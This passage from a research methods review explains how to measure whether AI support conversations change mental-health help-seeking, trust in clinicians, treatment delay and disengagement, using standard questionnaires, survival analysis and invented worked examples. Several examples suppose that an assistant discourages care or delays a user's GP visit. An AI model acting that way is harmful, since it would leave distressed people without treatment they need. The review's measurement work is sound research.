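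The share of people in therapy varies widely between samples. Luo and colleagues surveyed 270 regular users, of whom 12.6% were in therapy at the time and 38.1% had never had therapy. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 49.0% of participants were in therapy.

A person who isn't in treatment may still be able to get it, so asking only about current treatment isn't enough. Participants in care tended to use AI alongside it, while those outside care more often used it in place of care they would otherwise have sought. By their own account, then, some people without a clinician could have had one. The researchers could not tell whether AI had displaced other support or filled a gap, because they asked about everything at once and after the fact. A baseline questionnaire would need to ask separately whether the user has a clinician, could afford one and could get an appointment within, say,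 a month.

Even people who have a clinician may not get enough care. In *Prevalence of Mild to Moderate Mental Illness, Correlates of Treatment Patterns*, which covers US adults, 23.6% of those who had received treatment in the past year reported an unmet need for it, compared with 17.3% of those who had received none. If someone sees a therapist once a month but wants to go weekly, late-night conversations with an AI may not replace any professional care.

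The timing of the question matters because the conversation can change the answer. A user who says in June that the problem was never serious enough for a doctor may be describing the barrier that kept them away, or repeating what the assistant told them in January. An answer collected before the first conversation doesn't have this ambiguity. Memory may distort later answers too, as it seems to have done in the household surveys.

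Each barrier also needs its own question. Alissa counted the barriers each woman ticked and found that women with higher totals had weaker intentions to seek professional help. But a total of one could mean that a woman can't pay or that she would rather cope alone. An assistant might do nothing to improve access to care for a woman who can't pay, but it might persuade a woman who would rather cope alone that she doesn't need care.

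## How are willingness to seek help and trust in clinicians measured?

Asking users about barriers shows what might keep them from seeing a clinician. Measuring whether an AI conversation has made them more or less willing to see one requires different questions, and chatbot researchers have often written their own. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 experimental studies available by April 2021, which used a total of 203 measures. The studies cited no evidence of validity for 107 of these measures, and only two of the 203 concerned the delivery of care.

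Results are hard to compare when researchers write their own questions. Wilson, Deane and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Help-Seeking Intentions*, point out that 21% of young people in one study preferred to take personal problems to friends, compared with 88% in another. They could not tell how much of that gap came from the way researchers had asked.

### What the main questionnaires ask

The General Help-Seeking Questionnaire (GHSQ), developed by Wilson and colleagues, is one of the two standardised measures that Rickwood and colleagues found in widest use. Respondents rate how likely they would be to take a named problem to each of several people, such as a partner, a friend, a GP or a mental health professional, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). A final item covers seeking help from no one. Among 218 pupils at an Australian high school, the average rating for an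 emotional problem was 5.13 for a friend and 2.68 for a mental health professional. For suicidal thoughts, the averages were 4.34 and 3.05. Because ratings vary with the problem, a study has to specify which problem it covers.

The pupils' answers were consistent over three weeks (total scores correlated at 0.92) and across items (Cronbach's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is the maximum). There is also some evidence of validity, since pupils who had found earlier counselling helpful were more willing to see a professional again. However, White, Clough and Casey (2017), in *What do help-seeking measures assess?*, judged that existing measures of help-seeking intention were not robust.

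The total score is a poor outcome measure for research on AI. If a user's rating for friends falls from 6 to 3 while the rating for AI rises from 1 to 4, the total stays the same, even though the AI may have replaced the friends. Deane and Wilson (2007), in *Considerations for specifying problem-types, help-sources and scoring*, advise researchers to check whether people rate sources similarly before averaging the ratings. Ratings of informal sources can be inconsistent. In *Effectiveness of a Brief Digitized Contact-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health Stigma*, a study of young adults, alpha was about 0.80 for formal sources but only 0.51 to 0.55 for informal ones, perhaps because some people confide in friends but not in their parents.

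The Actual Help-Seeking Questionnaire (AHSQ) measures recent behaviour by asking whether respondents have gone to each of the same sources for a given problem within a set period (three weeks in the Australian study). Respondents also describe the problem briefly, so researchers can exclude a GP visit about a sore throat. Researchers usually score the answers as three yes-or-no results: whether the respondent sought any formal help, sought any informal help, or had a problem but sought no help. Because the pupils answered anonymously, Wilson and colleagues could not check their answers against appointment records. As evidence of validity, they report that the answers correlated with the pupils' earlier intentions to seek help, moderately for partners and relatives and weakly for professionals.

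The Mental Help Seeking Attitudes Scale (MHSAS) measures people's opinion of seeking professional help, which can be favourable even if they don't plan to seek it. Respondents rate seeing a mental health professional on nine seven-point scales between opposites, such as useful and useless. Totals range from 9 to 63, and higher scores are more favourable. In *A Vignette-Based Measure of Mental Health Literacy (PDR-V)*, the scale's alpha was 0.94. The original validation, *Mental help seeking attitudes scale (MHSAS)* (2018), tested 857 US adults and found that the scale worked in much the same way for people with different levels of distress. This matters for AI studies because users are often more distressed than non-users, and a scale that worked differently in the two groups could create a false difference between them. However, the adults had volunteered for a study advertised as a therapy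 questionnaire, so the sample probably included few people with no interest in therapy.

None of these three questionnaires measures trust. A standard choice for that is the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale, which Mark Hall and colleagues published in 2002. Patients rate their agreement with ten statements about their own doctor on a five-point scale, giving totals from 10 to 50. One statement is roughly that the doctor sometimes puts convenience ahead of the patient's needs, and agreeing with it lowers the score. Alpha was 0.93, and patients with higher scores were keener to stay with their doctor. Hall's group also wrote a parallel scale about doctors in general, and both scales have five-item versions. Replacing "doctor" with "therapist" would require testing the new wording, since statements about choosing treatments may fit talking therapy less well.

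### Trust in clinicians and preference for AI

A patient can trust her own therapist but have a low opinion of therapists in general. If an AI conversation weakens her trust in her own therapist, she may leave treatment. Someone without a therapist can only judge the profession, and losing trust in it may delay a first appointment.

Users' preference for AI over clinicians can change while their trust in clinicians stays the same, because the preference also depends on how much they trust the AI. Suppose 100 users rate their trust in clinicians and in an AI from 1 to 7, and prefer whichever they rate higher. In January, all 100 rate clinicians at 5, while 20 rate the AI at 6 and 80 rate it at 4, so 20% prefer the AI. By June, 50 users rate the AI at 6, so 50% prefer it, although average trust in clinicians is still 5.

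The preference for AI could have risen just as much because trust in clinicians fell, which would be more worrying. If nobody had changed their rating of the AI, but 30 of the 80 had lowered their rating of clinicians from 5 to 3, the share preferring AI would also be 50%, and average trust in clinicians would have fallen to 4.4. People's answers to a question about preference alone would be the same in both cases. The experiments by Shi and colleagues have this limitation, since they showed that people became more willing to choose an AI but not whether they thought any less of human helpers.

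Preference for AI can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to trust. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly and then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience as a reason for using it. Someone who turns to an AI at 2 a.m. because it is available may trust their therapist as much as before.

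### Does AI advice change trust in doctors?

Experiments that randomly assign patients to get AI advice and then measure their trust in their doctors seem to be rare. The closest are two in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), in which potential patients read scenarios about a doctor using AI. The experiments varied the type and timing of the AI support and measured trust in the resulting medical decision. But learning that a doctor has consulted an AI is different from getting an AI's advice before seeing the doctor.

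The better evidence on patients' use of AI comes from their own reports. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a study published in August 2026, most participants said that AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. Sometimes this was because the AI and the doctor agreed. One participant with stomach pain suspected a virus, but the AI and the doctor both thought recent meals were more likely to be the cause, and the participant trusted the doctor more afterward. In other cases the AI explained what a hurried doctor had said too briefly or too technically.

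When an AI and a doctor disagree, patients may lose trust in the AI rather than the doctor. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports this among the patients interviewed, but warns against reading the finding as a causal effect. People newly diagnosed with cancer also have strong reasons to side with their doctor, whereas someone with low mood can more easily stop seeing a clinician.

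Both sets of accounts come from people who could compare a doctor's opinion with the AI's, so they would leave out anyone the AI had discouraged from seeing a doctor. A direct test would take people waiting for a doctor's appointment, randomly assign them to discuss their symptoms with an AI or read a leaflet, and then measure trust in clinicians among all of them, including those who cancel.

### Adding chatbots to the questionnaire

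Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, added rows for chatbots and anonymous online sources to the GHSQ. Their 58 participants, all with clinically significant depression or anxiety, completed the questionnaire for both suicidal thoughts and general emotional problems.

Participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot for suicidal thoughts than to informal sources, such as friends and family, or formal ones, such as a therapist or GP. Their intention to use a chatbot was associated with their intention to use anonymous online sources, but not with their intention to use formal or informal help overall. In an analysis of individual sources that adjusted for each person's general willingness to seek help, people more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to turn to a partner and less inclined to turn to friends. More severe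 anxiety was associated with a stronger intention to use a chatbot, but not with intentions to use other sources.

The finding about friends could reflect substitution, but it could also arise if some respondents had a partner but few close friends and would not have called a friend anyway. Everyone answered at a single point in time, so the study cannot show whether using a chatbot changed anyone's intentions.

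The study found no link with formal help, but with only 58 participants, that is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers used Kendall's correlation, which compares how two sets of answers rank people. In a sample this size, the correlation must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.18 would be missed about half the time. The study could therefore have missed a modest tendency for people who favour chatbots to avoid therapists.

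The findings about partners and friends could be false positives. The standard GHSQ form names seven sources of help, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. Heo and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the link with friends in particular needs testing again in a larger sample.

Comparing a chatbot with a therapist also mixes two differences, because the chatbot is a machine and the therapist usually requires an appointment. *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention?*, a Japanese survey of adults with suicidal thoughts, avoids this by comparing crisis chat with a human to the same service with an AI.

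### From intention to contact

The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between saying one would seek help and seeking it. Three studies that recorded people's intentions and then followed them up found gaps of different sizes.

| Study | Problem the question referred to | Follow-up | Sought help | Link with intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 218 pupils | A hypothetical emotional problem | 3 weeks | 9%, from a mental health professional | Correlation of 0.17 |
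| Tomczyk and colleagues, 188 adults | Their current problems | 6 months | 25%, from a mental health professional | Correlation of 0.40 |
| Doll and colleagues, 307 people aged 16–40 | A hypothetical serious problem | 3 years | 22%, from any source | None detected |

The widest gap between stated willingness and later behaviour is in the Swiss study by Doll, Michel and colleagues (2021), *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems*. At the start, 260 of the 307 participants said they would probably or definitely seek professional help for a serious emotional problem. Over the next three years, 61 of those 260 (23%) sought help, as did 8 of the 47 (17%) who had said they would not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How badly participants' problems interfered with work and social life at the start predicted help-seeking much better.

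Most of the 199 people who said they would seek help but didn't had not necessarily changed their minds. The question they answered was about a serious problem, but the study counted anyone who said yes to a single screening question as having a mental health problem. Only 23% of participants had a current disorder at follow-up, so many of the others may never have developed a serious problem.

Tomczyk, Schomerus and colleagues (2020), in *Ready, Willing and Able?*, asked German adults with untreated depressive symptoms how likely they were to seek professional help for their current problems in the next three months. The 47 people who went on to seek help had rated their likelihood at 4.43 out of 7 on average, against 2.54 for the rest. Intention therefore predicts contact reasonably well when people already have the problem and the period is short. German health insurance covers the treatment,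 so cost stopped fewer people from acting on their intentions than it might elsewhere.

Across the German sample, each extra point of intention went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the share who sought professional help. A support conversation that raised intentions by half a point might then lead four more people in a hundred to seek help, and a trial would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. This estimate may be too high, because the people who sought help were also more depressed and more likely to have had treatment before, and changing someone's intentions changes neither of these. The link may be weaker still for suicidal thoughts. Among the Australian pupils, intention to see a professional about such thoughts correlated at only 0.04 with doing so, though very few pupils saw one.

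### Errors in what people report

Asking people about their past behaviour avoids the gap between intention and behaviour, but it relies on memory. Suppose 25% of one trial group and 20% of the other sought help, each person only once. If people in both groups forget a fifth of these contacts, the reported shares fall to 20% and 16%, and the difference shrinks from five percentage points to four. Misdating is a bigger problem for measuring time to first contact, because a March appointment that the user remembers as May appears two months later than it was. Short recall periods help, as does comparing the answers with visit records where participants agree.

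Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is harder to deal with in a trial of AI. If everyone overstates their willingness to see a clinician by the same amount, the difference between the groups is still accurate. But users whose assistant recommends a clinician every week learn which answer the researchers are hoping for. Their stated intentions could rise while their behaviour stays the same, and randomisation would not remove this error because only one group receives the recommendations. Questions about specific contacts, with dates, are less prone to the error than questions about willingness. Users should also answer on a separate form, not in the chat with the assistant under study.

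Most of these scales predate AI support, which makes some answers ambiguous. The GHSQ refers to "people", so a user who typed to an AI assistant most nights and told nobody else could truthfully rate "no one" at 7. Another user might write in the assistant under "other", and a third might be thinking of a therapy app when rating mental health professionals.

Deane and Wilson encourage researchers to add sources to the GHSQ but warn that this may change its reliability and validity. The safest way to add AI is to give it its own row and leave it out of every combined score. Alissa did this in an adapted version, which asked about AI but counted only mental health specialists and GPs as professional help. However, she used a five-point scale, so her averages cannot be compared directly with those from the seven-point original. *Effectiveness of a Brief Internet-Based Workplace Training Program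 to Support Help Seeking*, a 2026 trial, added internet-based treatment programmes, also left them out of its score for professional help, and kept the seven-point scale.

### A battery for a one-year study

A trial that follows users for a year could combine these measures at five points: baseline, then 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

| Measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AHSQ, with the month of first contact | All five | This is the outcome that matters most, and the month gives time to first contact |
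| GHSQ, about the user's current problem and the next three months | Baseline, 1, 3 and 6 months | Similar wording predicted contact in Germany; an intention stated at 12 months would have no later behaviour to compare it with |
| MHSAS | Baseline, 3 and 12 months | It can detect a change of opinion in users who have no current need for a professional |
| Five-item scales of trust in one's own clinician and in the profession | Baseline, 1, 6 and 12 months | Trust may fall before anyone cancels an appointment |
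| One question on whether the user would turn first to an AI or a clinician | All five | Beside the trust scores, it shows whether preference is changing on its own |
| Nine-question depression scale of the Patient Health Questionnaire | All five | It helps to distinguish users who stay away because they are better from those who are still unwell |

The GHSQ and AHSQ would each get two extra rows, one for general-purpose assistants and one for therapy or companion apps. The new rows should come after the original ones so that they cannot influence the original answers. The three-item intention scale in *Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention* is shorter, but it covers only mental health professionals and would miss a shift from friends to AI. All the measures together would take about 50 answers at baseline and 40 at each follow-up.

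The one-month questionnaire is early enough to detect a change in trust while the user may still be keeping appointments. The first intention question covers a period that ends at three months. Tomczyk and colleagues cite an average wait in Germany of 12.5 weeks between contacting a mental health professional and the first appointment, so someone who calls in the second month may not be seen until the fifth. The six-month questionnaire is late enough to record that appointment. By twelve months, many users who had only postponed a visit should have made it, which helps separate delay from substitution.

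Some users will have left their clinician by follow-up, so researchers should ask about trust in the clinician each user had at baseline, even if the user no longer goes, and ask separately about any new one. Otherwise a user who lost faith in one therapist and found a better one would seem to have gained trust, and a user who left and didn't find another would be missing from the average.

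## How are delayed treatment and disengagement from care measured?

A questionnaire can record the month in which a user first saw a professional and whether the user has since stopped going. To measure delay and disengagement from those answers, researchers have to decide when to start counting and how to classify people who get better on their own.

### When to start the clock

Studies traditionally measure delay from the onset of symptoms. Duration of untreated illness usually means the time from onset until treatment begins, so it is longer than the time to first contact if the first professional offers no treatment. *Pathways to mental health services for young people*, a systematic review, covers 15 studies that measured this duration, with estimates from one week to 45 years.

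How long an illness counts as untreated can depend heavily on the definition. *Potential predictors of delay in initial treatment contact*, a Japanese study, counts from the first episode of depression in a patient's life to the first antidepressant. Hung, Liu and Yang (2017), in *Untreated duration predicted the severity of depression at the two-year follow-up point*, count from the start of the current episode. Suppose someone was depressed for two months at 20, recovered without treatment, fell ill again at 40 and started an antidepressant three months later. The illness went untreated for 20 years by the Japanese definition and three months by Hung and colleagues'.

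Onset is also hard to date. The Japanese interviewers jogged patients' memories by asking, for example, whether they were already working in a particular department when the symptoms began.

Studies of AI support can also measure delay from a positive screening questionnaire or from the first AI conversation. Ruth, the invented user whose sleep problems began in November, is an example of how much this choice matters. In one version of her story, the assistant delays her first GP visit from mid-February to late May.

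| Clock starts at | Wait with the assistant | Wait without it |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, early November | 29 weeks | 15 weeks |
| First AI conversation, early January | 20 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Positive screening, early March | 11 weeks | Already in care |

The delay adds 14 weeks to Ruth's wait whether we measure from onset or from the conversation, but that nearly doubles the wait from onset and more than triples the wait from the conversation. A study that screened people in March and enrolled only those without a clinician would miss the delay, because without the assistant Ruth would already have had a clinician and been ineligible.

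Starting the clock at onset also creates a bias when researchers compare AI users with non-users. People who see a doctor within days of falling ill have little time to use an AI first, so AI users would look slower to seek care even if the AI had no effect. Starting at the first AI conversation avoids this, but non-users have no such date. In a trial, the clock can start for everyone on the day of randomisation.

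### Deciding, asking and getting an appointment

A waiting list can put months between a request for care and the appointment. Suppose an assistant persuades a user to ring a clinic in week 3 instead of week 9, and the clinic has a 12-week waiting list. The appointment moves from week 21 to week 15. A 12-week study that counts only attended appointments would find no effect, although the user asked for help six weeks sooner. Even a longer study might find none if the clinic has a fixed number of appointments, because when an assistant leads many more people to ring, the list grows but the clinic sees no more patients.

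Researchers need separate dates for the decision to seek help, the request for it and the first appointment. Only the user can supply the date of the decision, and it may be vague. Booking or referral systems hold the date of the request, and attendance records hold the date of the appointment.

Eight studies in the *Pathways* review divided the delay into the time people took to seek help and the time referral took. Seeking help took longer in three studies and referral in five. An AI assistant can probably do more about the time before people seek help, but official waiting times usually exclude it. According to the NHS, 89.6% of patients who finished treatment with its Talking Therapies service in July 2025 had started it within six weeks. That wait runs from referral to the first attended treatment appointment, so it excludes the months a patient may have spent deciding whether to seek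 help. The percentage also excludes anyone who gave up waiting.

### Counting people who are still waiting

Waiting times can look very short when they leave out people who are still waiting. Children and young people who got NHS-funded mental health support in early 2025 had waited a median of 14 days, according to NHS Providers, which represents health trusts in England. In the next quarter, the 381,230 who were still waiting for a first contact had waited a median of 280 days.

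Survival analysis is a family of methods that keep such people in the calculation. If a user has gone 26 weeks without seeing a clinician when the study ends, researchers know only that the wait is longer than 26 weeks. They censor the user at that point, meaning they use the information up to week 26 and assume nothing about what comes later. They do the same with someone who stops answering in week 8.

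The Kaplan-Meier curve plots the share of people who have not yet made contact. Each time someone makes contact, researchers divide the number who do so (dⱼ) by the number still under observation and without contact just before (nⱼ). The share still without contact at time t is the product of the remaining fractions up to then:

S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

In a hypothetical group of ten users, two see a clinician in week 4, two stop answering in week 8, one sees a clinician in week 10, and another does in week 20. The other four have not seen a clinician by week 26.

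| Week | Under observation, no contact yet | See a clinician | Share still without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 × 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 × 5/6 = 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 × 4/5 = 0.53 |

By week 26, an estimated 47% of users have seen a clinician. The figure would be 40% if researchers assumed that the two users who stopped answering never saw one, and 50% if they left those two out. The 47% estimate assumes that these two were as likely to see a clinician as the users who kept answering, which would be wrong if they stopped because they had found a therapist.

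Researchers often compare two groups using a hazard ratio, which is the ratio of the rates at which people who have not yet seen a clinician do so. If 3% of the remaining users in an AI group and 4% in a control group see a clinician each week, the hazard ratio is about 0.75. After 26 weeks, 55% of the AI group and 65% of the control group will have seen one. With weekly rates of 0.3% and 0.4%, the ratio is the same but the shares are only 7.5% and 9.9%, so a hazard ratio is of little use to a health service unless the shares are reported too.

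A single hazard ratio can also hide a delay if people eventually catch up. If ten of 100 people in the control group see a clinician in week 6, ten of 100 in the AI group see one in week 20, and nobody else goes, the hazard ratio over 26 weeks is about 0.95, where 1 means no difference. Yet the AI users who sought care did so 14 weeks later than those in the control group.

This delay would show up in the difference in average waiting time within a fixed window, known as the difference in restricted mean survival time. Anyone who has not gone by week 26 counts as having waited 26 weeks. The average wait is 24.0 weeks in the control group and 25.4 in the AI group, a difference of 1.4 weeks. The difference may look small because it is averaged over 100 people, most of whom would not have gone anyway. When some people stop answering, the average wait is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve,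 which is 18.7 weeks for the ten users in the table.

### Users who get better

The measures described so far count everyone who has not seen a clinician as still waiting, although many of them will no longer need to go. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* (Roach, Stanislaus Sureshkumar and colleagues, 2023) pooled five studies of 1,011 people who had symptoms but received no specific treatment. About 54% had recovered a year later, and the rate ranged from 47% to 64% across the studies. The true rate may be higher for people whose symptoms have just begun, because studies that recruit people who are ill on a given day tend to miss short episodes. Recovery is also common within the length of a typical trial. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites research in which 23% of cases of untreated depression remitted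 within three months and 32% within six.

Recovery is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event of interest or, as here, removes the reason for it. The invented trial below follows 100 distressed users in each group for six months.

| What happened first | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a clinician | 30 | 20 |
| Recovered without seeing one | 30 | 45 |
| Neither, so still unwell without care | 40 | 35 |

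If researchers count everyone who saw no clinician as delayed, the AI seems to raise the number from 70 to 80. This overstates the harm, since the whole increase consists of people who got better. Excluding recovered users is also misleading, because it undoes the randomisation. Among the remaining users, 40 out of 70 (57%) went without care in the control group and 35 out of 55 (64%) in the AI group, so the AI still looks harmful even though it left fewer people unwell and without care.

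Censoring people when they recover causes a similar error. The Kaplan-Meier method then treats them as if they were as likely to see a clinician as people who are still ill. If all the recoveries in the AI group came before the first clinic visit, the method would estimate that 36% of the group saw a clinician, when only 20% did. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such estimates describe an ideal world in which the competing event doesn't exist.

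The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability of having the event of interest by a given time without having had a competing event. For each date, researchers multiply the share of users who have so far neither recovered nor seen a clinician by the proportion of those users who see one on that date, then add up the products. In the invented trial, the cumulative incidence of seeing a clinician is 30% without AI and 20% with it. Researchers should also report the cumulative incidence of recovery.

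Recovery can be temporary, unlike death, the usual competing event in medical studies. Roach and colleagues point out that people who had recovered at one year may have relapsed later. A study of AI support would need to keep measuring symptoms after a user recovers and count the user as needing care again if the symptoms return.

### Unmet need as an outcome

A better main outcome for most trials is unmet need, defined as symptoms above a set threshold and no contact with a professional. On the nine-question depression scale, the threshold could be the commonly used score of 10. In the invented trial, 40% of the control group and 35% of the AI group have unmet need at six months.

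If researchers measured unmet need only at the end of the study, they would miss Ruth's delay, because she has seen her GP by the end of June. They can instead add up the weeks each user spends above the threshold without having seen anyone. If Ruth stays unwell throughout, her total is 20 weeks with the assistant and 6 without it. This requires frequent symptom questionnaires, perhaps monthly, and some assumption about the weeks in between.

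Other studies define unmet need by asking people whether they needed care and did not get it. *Heterogeneity in Unmet Treatment Need and Barriers to Accessing Mental Health Services*, a study of distressed US military personnel, uses both this question and a record of whether they received any services. Using both identifies people who had some treatment but needed more, whereas a measure of contact alone would count them as served. However, people's answers depend on what they believe they need, which an AI assistant may have changed. A symptom threshold is therefore safer as the main outcome, with the question as a supplement, although the threshold also counts people with mild symptoms who have sensibly decided to manage alone as having unmet need.

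### Leaving treatment

Disengagement is harder to define, because many people who are no longer in treatment have not disengaged. *Disengagement from early psychosis intervention services* describes 225 patients, of whom 100 were not in treatment at nine months. Sixty of these had transferred to other services, died or moved abroad, and the other 40 had dropped out.

Missed appointments are the earliest sign of disengagement, and researchers can report them as a share of those scheduled. A longer gap in contact is stronger evidence. *Short-term disengagement from early intervention service for first-episode psychosis* defines disengagement as at least three months without contact despite a need for treatment. *Treatment Engagement of Psychotic Patients with a Mobile Mental Health Unit*, a Greek study, uses a six-month threshold because some stable patients preferred appointments two or three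 months apart, but it also classes anyone who attends less than 80% of scheduled sessions as disengaged. The threshold should depend on the treatment plan, since three months is a long absence from weekly therapy but a normal interval between medication reviews.

Records should also show who decided to end treatment. The NHS Data Dictionary's *DISCHARGE FROM IMPROVING ACCESS TO PSYCHOLOGICAL THERAPIES SERVICE REASON* has separate codes for endings that both sides agreed on, endings earlier than the professional planned, and endings earlier than the patient requested. Agreed endings and discharges that the patient did not want are not disengagement.

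Measured dropout rates depend heavily on how dropout is defined. Pannekoek, Byrne and Fursland (2013), in *Definition of dropout affect rates, predictors and outcomes*, applied four definitions to the same 249 outpatients in cognitive behavioural therapy for eating disorders. Of these patients, 10% had left within 30 days, 26% before the tenth session, 40% without mutual agreement and 56% before completing the prescribed sessions. When treatment has a digital part, researchers also have to decide whether leaving that part unfinished counts as dropping out. Eicher, Fenski and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and reporting treatment dropout in blended therapy for mental health*, studied 147 patients who combined therapy sessions with online modules. Therapists judged that 67% had ended treatment early, but the dropout rate was 92% when it included everyone who hadn't finished all their assigned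 modules. A patient who stops using the online part may still see the therapist every week.

Pannekoek and colleagues recommend relying on the therapist's judgement, the only one of their four rules associated with how well treatment had worked. But therapists don't always know why a patient left. O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues (*'I Just Stopped Going'*, 2019) interviewed 32 adolescents who had ended treatment for depression without their therapist's agreement. Eighteen were dissatisfied, often with things the therapist seemed unaware of. Four had lives too unstable for therapy at the time, and ten felt they had got what they needed. If an AI conversation helped someone to recover and leave therapy early, researchers who relied only on the therapist's judgement could record the recovery as harm.

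A workable rule for a trial would be to take users who have a clinician at baseline and count them as disengaged if they meet three conditions: they end treatment early or miss three months of planned contact, they have not moved to another professional, and they still have symptoms above the threshold. A patient whose symptoms are below the threshold because of medication may still need it, so researchers should keep measuring symptoms for some months after the patient stops taking it. They also need attendance data for three months after the last date they want to classify, because they can't identify a three-month gap until it has passed.

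### What self-reports and records miss

Researchers can get the dates and reasons from users themselves or from several kinds of record. Each has different gaps.

| Source | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Privately paid therapy, the decision to seek help, reasons for leaving | Visits that people forget, misdate or prefer not to mention |
| Appointment data | Requests, waiting times, cancellations, missed appointments | Care from other providers |
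| Insurance claims | Dated visits to any provider the insurer pays | Privately paid therapy, time on waiting lists, most missed appointments |
| Clinical notes | The reason for a visit, what the patient discussed, why treatment ended | Whatever the clinician did not ask about or write down |

People's reports of their care can differ widely from administrative records. *Discrepancies between survey and administrative data* (Drapeau, Boyer and Diallo, 2011) linked a survey in Quebec to the public insurer's register of payments to doctors. Of 637 people with a recorded mental health visit in the previous year, about 75% had said in the survey that they had not talked to a doctor about their mental health. Older people were more likely to leave visits out, while people with a psychiatric disorder or with frequent or recent visits were less likely to.

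Some of those answers may have been right. Drapeau and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees a GP about diabetes and mentions feeling tired and nervous. The GP notices early signs of depression and enters both diagnoses on the claim. The register then contains a mental health visit, but the patient never sought help for a mental health problem, so the patient's answer is arguably better for a study of help-seeking.

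Administrative records can also miss visits about mental health. In *Primary mental health care visits in self-reported data versus provincial administrative records*, Palin, Goldner and colleagues studied 145 people in British Columbia who had seen a GP about their mental health according to both sources. Almost half (49%) reported more visits than the records showed, 24% reported fewer and 27% matched exactly. GPs there entered only one diagnosis per claim, so a visit about back pain and depression could be recorded as back pain alone. When the researchers counted all visits to the patient's main GP for any diagnosis, exact matches rose to 51%, but a quarter of the patients still reported more mental health visits than this broader count.

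Patients' reports of their healthcare use can match insurance records on average even when they don't match for individuals. *Agreement between self-reports and statutory health insurance claims data on healthcare utilization* (Barata Garcia, Kliemt and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sources for 274 psychiatric patients in Germany over six months. The patients reported an average of 4.5 outpatient psychiatric contacts and the insurers recorded 4.6, but agreement for individuals was poor (an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). Self-reports might therefore be accurate enough for a trial that compares average numbers of visits but too inaccurate for one that measures time to first contact.

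Patients remembered more intensive types of care better. Kappa for whether they had used a service at all was 0.67 for psychiatric day care and 0.03 for outpatient care. The outpatient kappa understates the agreement because 95% of the patients had a recorded outpatient visit, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The researchers also treated blank answers as "no".

A simple question about professional help can produce more accurate answers. In *Assessing Unmet Need for Mental Healthcare Among Adults in Germany*, 70.6% of people who said they had needed and sought help had a recorded contact with a mental health professional, compared with 7.9% of those who said they had needed help but not sought it. The researchers suggest that some of the 7.9% had an introductory consultation that led to no treatment, and did not think of it as help.

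Distress also affects what people report, which is a more serious problem for trials of AI support. Rhodes and Fung (2004), in *Self‐reported use of mental health services versus administrative records*, linked survey answers to records for 23,063 people in Ontario. Highly distressed people reported more use of mental health services than their records showed, and the tendency to remember old visits as recent did not explain the difference. If an assistant relieves distress, its users may report fewer visits than the control group even when both groups made the same number. Randomisation would not remove this error, because the assistant would have caused it.

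People under-report their use of health services less when the recall period is short. In a meta-analysis that Drapeau and colleagues cite, the probability of under-reporting was 26% for recall periods of one to four months, 40% for six months and 50% for twelve. In a one-year study, an extra survey question at nine months about recent visits would avoid asking people to remember half a year.

Records don't depend on memory, but their coding can be incomplete. *Recording of patients' mental health and quality of life-related outcomes* found that coded primary care data in the UK substantially under-record distress. The free text of clinical notes may contain what the codes leave out, but it takes much longer to analyse.

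If users consent to linking their records, researchers can take visit dates from the records and ask users about private care and why they sought care. They should also analyse each source separately, because an assistant that steers people towards therapists they pay for themselves could reduce the visits in insurance claims while increasing total care.

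## Do people who use AI for support see professionals less?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which people answer once and from memory. In one survey, more than a quarter of AI users reported fewer visits to professionals. In another, AI users were no more likely than non-users to seek professional help. In a third, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot. These results could all be accurate without showing how AI use affects later care.

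### Users who report fewer visits

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 through a commercial online panel in October 2025. The 28% that Ueda-Ballmer reported comes from this survey. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it had no special appeal for AI enthusiasts. Of the respondents, 638 used AI for mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week, and 511 of those had ever seen a mental health professional. The researchers asked these 511 whether they had seen professionals less, more or about as often since they began using AI.

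| Group | People | Less | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

The main weakness of the 28.4% figure is the lack of a comparison group. People finish therapy, move house and lose their insurance whether or not they use AI, and the researchers did not ask non-users about changes in their visits. If 28% of non-users would also have reported fewer visits, the figure would be no evidence that AI use reduces visits. The question also covers a different period for each user, since one may have started using AI two years earlier and another the month before.

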